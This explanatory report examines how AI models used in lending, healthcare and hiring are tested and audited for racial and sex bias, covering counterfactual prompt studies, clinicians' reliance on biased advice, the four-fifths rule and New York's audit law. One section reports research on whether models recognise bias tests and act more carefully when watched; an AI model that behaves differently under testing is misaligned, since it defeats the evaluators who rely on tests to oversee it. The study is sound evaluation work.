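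Test results also depend on how a prompt signals the user's race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signalled race with a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. Changing the type of signal affected the answers more than changing the race did. The signals' effects on the answers had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of signal, but 0.66 between users of the same race with different types. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

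*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that very explicit statements of identity produced stronger bias than subtler signals. In the mortgage test, names likewise produced only 15% to 29% of the gap that stated race did. A test should use the signals the model will receive in practice, with several names for each group.

The purpose of the test determines how much the overlap between race and class matters. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned racial prejudice needs names that suggest the same class but different races. A lender has less need to separate the two, because an applicant's name is not a good reason to charge more, whether it suggests race or class. The prompt already contains the applicant's income, debts and credit score, so any consistent effect of the name is a fault that the lender should fix.

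### When identity should change the answer

A patient's identity is sometimes medically relevant. A doctor who sees a 25-year-old woman with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy, and a test that required the same answer for a man would penalise good advice. Sickle cell disease, one of the conditions in the pain study, is more common among Black people, so a model might reasonably treat the patient's race as evidence about the diagnosis. Young and Matthews repeated their analysis without the sickle cell case and reached the same conclusions.

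Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest listing such exceptions before the test and stating which direction of difference would be medically defensible. If providers wrote the list after seeing the results, they could find a medical excuse for almost any disparity. A list would also let outside doctors object to a particular exception. For example, they might accept that a patient's sex affects which tests a model recommends for abdominal pain, but not that it affects how severe the model judges the pain to be.

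### Real files and borderline cases

Invented test cases are tidier than real files, which can contain biased wording. Suppose a nurse writes that a Black patient "claims" to be in severe pain but that a White patient "is" in severe pain. If a tester changes only the name on the first note, the word "claims" stays in both versions. The model may give both the same low priority and pass the test, although in practice it would rank Black patients lower whenever staff wrote about them this way. Young and Matthews cite research in which a single sentence of stigmatising language changed how models prioritised emergency patients. A tester should therefore vary the wording of notes as well as the name.

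However, tests with real records don't always reveal more bias. Young and Matthews also describe an earlier study by another group, which gave 40 real hospital cases to GPT-4 and Gemini in every combination of race and sex. Neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

The difficulty of the cases also matters. In a first trial, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Their answers could not differ between groups, so the researchers removed the rating. In the mortgage test, one model approved every application, which made an approval gap impossible. The gaps in that study were largest for weaker applicants, so a lender should test mainly cases near its cut-off, where a small bias is most likely to change the decision.

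### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more carefully when it recognises that someone is testing it for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of the same application under names associated with different races. The models ranked all four equally every time. In a separate session, the researchers asked the models what the request had been for, without suggesting that it was a test. Their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

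The models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests bias tests just as often. The equal ranks are therefore not good evidence that the models were hiding their preferences. They show only that models rank otherwise identical applications equally when the instructions allow ties, which would be a poor basis for claiming that a model is fair.

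To improve the test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four applicants different qualifications and varied who had which, so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality. Only 2% of the models' open-ended answers then identified the request as a bias test. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose bias testing for 70% of these requests, but also for 74% of similar requests with no racial comparison. The disguised test found no significant effect of race. An applicant's position in the list had an effect at least comparable to that of any name, and being listed first raised an applicant by about a tenth of a place.

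A test is easier to disguise when the tool assesses one person at a time, because the tester can send each version in a separate session so that the model never receives both together. Leaving out a line such as "Race: Black" from a loan application also helps, since real US applications seldom include one when they reach a model.

Even a well-disguised test covers only the prompts and settings that the tester used. In the study by Tripathy and Buckmann, the model treated Black and White names almost identically, but its internal calculations still distinguished them, and the distinction grew through most stages of processing. The model did not use this information to decide these applications, but a lender can't assume the same after rewriting the model's instructions.

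### What people do with biased advice

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch a tool's mistakes. Whether this reduces bias depends on which mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 20 of every 100 in group B. If loan officers reverse half of these refusals in each group, 5 and 10 wrongful refusals remain, so the gap falls from ten percentage points to five. If they reverse half in A but only a fifth in B, 5 and 16 remain, so the gap widens to 11 points even though every reversal was correct.

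In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants, with or without a risk score to help them. Participants who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score was. Seeing it also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for White defendants. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen found that people also handled advice about loan applications poorly.

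Professional training does not solve the problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 US hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the advice they saw came from an ordinary AI model and some from deliberately biased ones, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians were also given an explanation in the form of an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

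| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost far more from biased advice than they gained from ordinary advice. The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An explanation can help only if the clinician notices that it makes no sense, and a busy clinician may instead take it as a sign that the advice is sound.

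The wording of the advice may matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam and colleagues (2022) described mental health emergencies to 438 clinicians and 516 other people and asked whether they would call for medical help or the police. Without advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. A hospital could try replacing recommendations with flags in its own tools, although one experiment can't show that this would work for diagnosis or lending.

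A newer experiment suggests that people still follow biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the AI was unbiased. When the AI favoured one race, they chose the candidates it recommended up to 90% of the time. Some followed it even when they had a low opinion of its recommendations.

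A model's advice can make doctors' decisions more accurate and still leave a gap between patient groups. In an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2025), 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. After the doctors saw advice from GPT-4, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so the gap hardly changed, going from 16 to 15 percentage points.

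In all these experiments, participants knew that no real person would be harmed, and they had little time to learn a tool's weaknesses. Staff who use a tool for months may learn when to distrust it, or may stop checking it. Data on real mortgages show what happens in ordinary practice but can't isolate the effect of biased advice. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* compares lenders' decisions with recommendations from automated systems that do not use race. Differences in applicants' finances explained most of the racial disparity in refusals, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. At least part of that gap came from risks the researchers could not observe directly.

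*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical White applicants, even with the same loan officer. Lenders that relied more on automated systems had smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. Removing the human reviewer could therefore narrow the gap in access and widen the gap in cost, so a lender needs to measure both.

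### What a requirement would have to say

The main rules seldom require either kind of test. The AI Act, ISO/IEC TS 12791 and the US nondiscrimination rule for hospitals all let the organisation choose the method, so none expressly requires a counterfactual test. US lenders have a separate reason to run one, because the federal credit rule still forbids disparate treatment. A lender would struggle to defend a model that raised the interest rate when only the applicant's race changed.

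Rules on human review mostly concern what reviewers can do. Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. It does not require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch biased advice. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were free to ignore the model, and their accuracy still fell by 11 percentage points.

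The final draft of TS 12791 comes closer, because its last stage tests the whole system, including how people use it. Regulators of medical devices in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom also advised developers in 2021 to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team", but this is only guidance. Tests under Colorado's draft insurance regulation would compare insurers' actual approval rates and prices, which include the effects of staff decisions. These tests could reveal a disparity without showing whether the model or the staff caused it.

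A requirement for a counterfactual test could read:

The provider tests the system with the model version, instructions and settings that customers will use. Before the test, it lists and justifies any characteristic that may properly affect the decision. It takes at least 1,000 cases from real files, most close to the cut-off, and replaces the identifying details. It submits each case several times for every group, using at least ten names per group. The provider reports the difference in favourable decisions between groups, the margin of uncertainty, how often identical submissions get different answers, and all missing answers. It repeats the test after any change to the model, instructions or settings.

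The number of cases needed depends on how small a disparity the test should detect. If changing the name alters 5% of decisions, a provider needs about 1,000 cases to have a good chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points. With 50 cases, it could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more. Running 1,000 cases through a language model is cheap. The 24 model configurations in the pain study produced more than 58,000 answers, and those from commercial services cost less than $16 in total.

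Testing people costs much more, so it makes sense to require it only where staff have the final say in serious decisions:

The provider recruits people who make these decisions in their jobs and randomly assigns them to decide the same cases without advice, with the system's advice, or with advice that contains a known bias. For each group of applicants or patients, it reports how often participants make the right decision under each condition. If the provider relies on explanations or human review to control bias, it reports how much of the known bias these safeguards remove.

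Providers could run such an experiment once for each type of use, with written cases so that no real patient or applicant receives biased advice. A small hospital or lender could not do this for every tool it buys, but it can record the tool's advice next to the final decision and compare how often staff overturn the advice for each group. The record would show, for example, whether loan officers overturn advice to refuse a loan far more often for some groups than for others, but not which decisions were right.

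## Thresholds and audits: what it takes to pass

Limiting disparity requires a numerical threshold and someone to check whether a system meets it. The best-known threshold, four-fifths, comes from US employment law. The fullest public record of compulsory bias audits also comes from hiring, because New York City requires employers to publish their audits, while banks and hospitals seldom publish bias tests.

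### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and had little to do with job performance. The court held that they broke the law even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a common framework for using such tests properly.

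Under the four-fifths rule in those guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. An employer that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.80 and just passes. If it selects 39 women, it fails. An employer that fails can still keep its test if it validates it by producing evidence that the test measures something the job requires. The rule was meant to identify cases that need a closer look, not to decide them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

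The federal government is now abandoning the guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). That opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. The numerical threshold will probably remain in use because states and auditors have copied it into their own rules.

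### What the ratio hides

Suppose a small lender approves 40 of 50 men and 32 of 50 women. The ratio of the approval rates is exactly 0.80, so the lender passes. But the 95% interval, the range of true ratios reasonably consistent with these results, runs from about 0.62 to 1.03, so women's real chance of approval could be anywhere from less than two-thirds of men's to slightly higher than men's. If the lender had refused one more woman, it would have failed with a ratio of 0.78. Even a lender of this size that gave women and men the same 72% chance of approval would fail about 7% of the time.

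The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.95, which looks close to equal, but the lender refuses women at twice the rate of men (10% versus 5%). When selection rates are low, a small gap can produce a low ratio. A care programme that admits 3% of one group and 2% of another has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, although the gap is only one percentage point.

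Applying the 0.80 threshold to a medical test would be worse. A screening tool that detects 95% of cancers in one group and 76% in another would pass, because the ratio is 0.80, even though it misses 5% of cancers in the first group and 24% in the second.

### Significance tests

The usual way to deal with chance is a significance test. It estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one if the two groups' true rates were equal. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a gap is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The table applies a common test for comparing two rates:

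| Applicants in each group | Approval rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% and 64% | 0.80 | Pass | 0.07 |
| 50 | 80% and 62% | 0.78 | Fail | 0.047 |
| 500 | 80% and 64% | 0.80 | Pass | Below 0.001 |
| 500,000 | 80% and 79.7% | 0.996 | Pass | Below 0.001 |

The first and third lenders have the same approval rates, but only the third has a significant gap, because it has ten times as many applicants. The second lender's result depends on the choice of test. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method that statisticians often use for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the gap would no longer be significant.

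The fourth lender's gap is only 0.3 percentage points, yet chance would almost never produce it in a sample that large. With enough data, nearly any real difference becomes significant, however small. A rule that banned significant differences would therefore be strictest for the largest lenders and would rarely catch small ones. (The gap still means 1,500 extra refusals, and a significance test cannot show whether that matters.)

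Some rules, such as Colorado's draft for life insurers, require action only when a gap is both large and statistically significant. Under such a rule, the fourth lender doesn't have to act because its gap is small, but neither does the first, whose gap may be large. It is better to compare the whole interval with the limit. With a limit of five percentage points, the fourth lender clearly passes, since its true gap is almost certainly below half a point. The third clearly fails, with a gap between about 10 and 22 points. The first lender's gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 33 points, so its result is undecided and it should collect more data.

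### How Virginia sets its limits

Virginia requires its state agencies to test AI systems that affect individuals for bias. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* explains how, and it is unusual in suggesting actual numbers. Agencies start from a ratio of 0.80 and no statistically significant difference in error rates, then set stricter limits for decisions with high stakes, such as those on credit or housing. The guidebook gives these examples:

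| Measure | Limit before launch | Warning level in use | Critical level in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates | At least 0.85 | Below 0.85 | Below 0.80 |
| Gap in false positive rates | At most 5 points | Above 3 points | Above 5 points |
| Gap in false negative rates | At most 5 points | Above 3 points | Above 5 points |

An agency that finds a disparate impact must document it, then consider whether a legitimate need justifies it and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. If the disparity is not justified, the agency must fix it before deploying the system. The guidebook calls the four-fifths rule "a screening tool, not a safe harbor", so a ratio above 0.80 does not excuse an agency from looking further.

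The thresholds are often too precise for the data. The guidebook recommends at least 100 people per group. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people in both groups, and an agency tests it on 100 qualified people from each. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than five percentage points between the groups' error rates about a third of the time. The guidebook also recommends daily automated monitoring for high-risk systems. If an agency decided 50 cases a day from each of two groups and approved 72% of both on average, the ratio of their daily approval rates would fall below the critical 0.80 on roughly one day in 14. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts. Pooling a month's decisions would avoid most of these false alarms.

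The limits can also conflict with one another. In the earlier made-up example, 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. If the lender approved 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in A, the five-point limits would let it approve at most 95% of repayers and 15% of defaulters in B. At those maximums, it would approve 74% of A and 55% of B, a ratio of 0.74. The lender could meet all three limits only by changing how it treats group A. The guidebook warns that a system usually cannot satisfy every definition of fairness and tells agencies to choose, so they should not copy the whole table into a contract.

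### The argument over a fixed number

With a fixed limit, an organisation knows in advance what it has to achieve, which helps small organisations most. A hospital can also compare two vendors' tools on the same terms. Enforcement is cheaper too, because an inspector can check a calculation more easily than a long written justification.

The cancer example shows that no single limit suits every use of AI, but separate limits may still work for particular uses.

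People can also game a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.8, and a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 39 of 100 in another, a ratio of 0.78. If it discourages five weak applicants in the second group from applying, it approves 39 of 95, and the ratio rises to 0.82. The lender now passes without approving any more loans. Gerchick and colleagues describe a related worry, "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the best result. Rules without a number can be gamed in the same ways, and they also let the organisation choose the limit. Fixing the data in advance and reporting the number of applicants as well as the ratio would make gaming easier to spot.

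A third objection is that organisations treat a limit as permission for any gap within it. A lender with 10,000 applicants from each of two groups could approve 6,000 and 4,800 and report that it had passed. It would then have little reason to look for a model that narrowed the gap. Virginia's warning level helps a little. A duty to publish the ratio would help more, since customers could then tell 0.81 from 0.99.

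The Office of Legal Counsel makes a more fundamental objection, which applies to any rule that makes a disparity costly:

1. The US Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so.
2. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group.
3. An employer whose results differ by race faces possible liability, and it can reduce that risk by changing its decisions to improve the numbers.
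4. A rule that bases liability on disparities alone therefore pushes employers towards decisions based on race.

The city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after White firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

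The third step is the weakest, because an employer can also respond by showing that its test is useful or by finding a better one. The pressure on the employer depends on what happens when a disparity exceeds the limit. If the disparity only triggers an investigation, and a sound justification ends it, the employer has little reason to adopt a quota. If justification is slow, expensive and uncertain, adjusting the results may look safer. The Office of Legal Counsel would solve this by accepting almost any rational business purpose as a justification, but then few disparities would lead to a change. For lending and healthcare, a limit that triggers a search for the cause is easier to defend than one that decides the case.

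### What New York's audits calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

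The auditor calculates each group's selection rate or, if the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses. Auditors do this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool.

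An audit that compares the shares of men and women scoring above the median can miss a disparity at the cut-off an employer actually uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

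The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The calculation does not compare qualified candidates, so it cannot show whether the tool rejects them more often in one group than in another. It also does not cover what managers do with the scores. The law's racial categories are now uncertain too, because they come from the EEO-1 report, a federal workforce survey that the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish.

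Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total across 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The missing data may matter more, because in 83% of the audits the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law leaves those people out of the calculation.

Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 40 applicants is unknown. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140 and the ratio 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, since the applicants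 with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

Some audits barely reflected how the tool was really used. The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

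### Compliance and enforcement

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports a systematic search for audits, conducted soon after the law took effect. The search found 13 separate audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, 96% were above 0.8. This is consistent with the later finding that about half of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because a single audit contains many ratios. Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them, so the tools whose audits are missing may have worse ratios.

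The small number of audits does not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer that gives interviews slightly more weight than the software's score can decide that the law does not apply. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, which is why Wright and colleagues called the situation "null compliance". A later search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

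In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked employers. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years, and that when auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff directed only three to the right place.

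The lack of complaints is unsurprising, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. If the employer has published no notice, they don't know there is anything to complain about. Relying on complaints would work no better for refused borrowers or for patients whom a triage tool ranked too low.

The city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025. In January 2026, DLA Piper warned employers that the city might become stricter.

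### What an auditor needs

Auditors have criticised the law too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems they had with the law's data requirements and impact ratios while building software for these audits. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

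An auditor's access to a system determines which problems the auditor can find. If a bank sends only a spreadsheet of past decisions, the auditor can calculate approval rates but may not notice if the bank left out its worst three months. An auditor who can submit new applications to the model can also run a counterfactual test. Finding out which input causes a disparity usually requires access to the model's internal parts. A bank can provide this access without giving away its model by letting auditors run their own tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the underlying calculations.

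An auditor can be a separate company and still not be independent. Employers in New York choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor known for unfavourable reports may lose work. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which it had declared a failure. Employers may not publish failures, but the public can't tell. Licensing auditors would help, as would requiring a company to disclose every auditor it hired that year, so that it could not keep only the most favourable report. Another option is to let the people affected help choose the auditor, as the lending company Upstart tried when it agreed on a monitor with two advocacy groups.

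The auditor also needs the deployer's own recent data, the version of the tool that staff now use, and a passing criterion set before the test. A failure must also have consequences. Local Law 144 gives employers a reason not to publish their results, because an employer that publishes a low ratio attracts attention and possibly a discrimination claim, while one that publishes nothing has so far run little risk. Gerchick and colleagues suggest requiring employers to register a compliant audit with the regulator before they use a tool.

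New York and Virginia each supply some of what an audit needs:

| Need | New York's law | Virginia's guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Not specified | Contracts should let agencies test the vendor's tool and see enough of the model |
| Independence | Outside auditor, whom the employer chooses and pays | Agencies check vendors' claims but also test their own systems |
| Real data | Pooled or invented data allowed in some cases | Tests on data from Virginia's own population |
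| Criterion | None | Agency sets it, starting from a ratio of 0.80 |
| Duty to act | None | No deployment until the agency fixes or justifies the disparity |

A rule that combined New York's requirements for an outside auditor and publication with Virginia's criterion and duty to act would be much stronger than either alone. It would also cost more, so it makes most sense for systems that decide many people's loans or care. A management-system certificate would not be a substitute for such a rule.

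### What an audit report can support

An audit supports claims about the decisions it measured. A lender's auditor might write:

In 2025, the lender approved 60% of 4,500 women and 66% of 4,500 men who passed its affordability check. The gap was six percentage points, with a margin of error of two points. The lender had set a limit of three points beforehand, so it failed the test.

The report shows that women who could afford a loan were less likely to get one, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Because the report covers only final decisions, it would take further investigation to establish whether the model or the staff caused the gap. Whether the gap is unlawful would also have to be investigated.

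If the gap had been one point with the same margin of error, the auditor could have said the lender met its limit for women and men in 2025. That finding would not cover race, interest rates, or a new model the lender introduced in 2026. A hospital should be equally careful with a vendor's report from another site, since its own patients, cut-off and staff may differ.

No audit can show that a tool is free of bias, because nobody can test every group, measure and use. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit omitted the number of applicants in each group.
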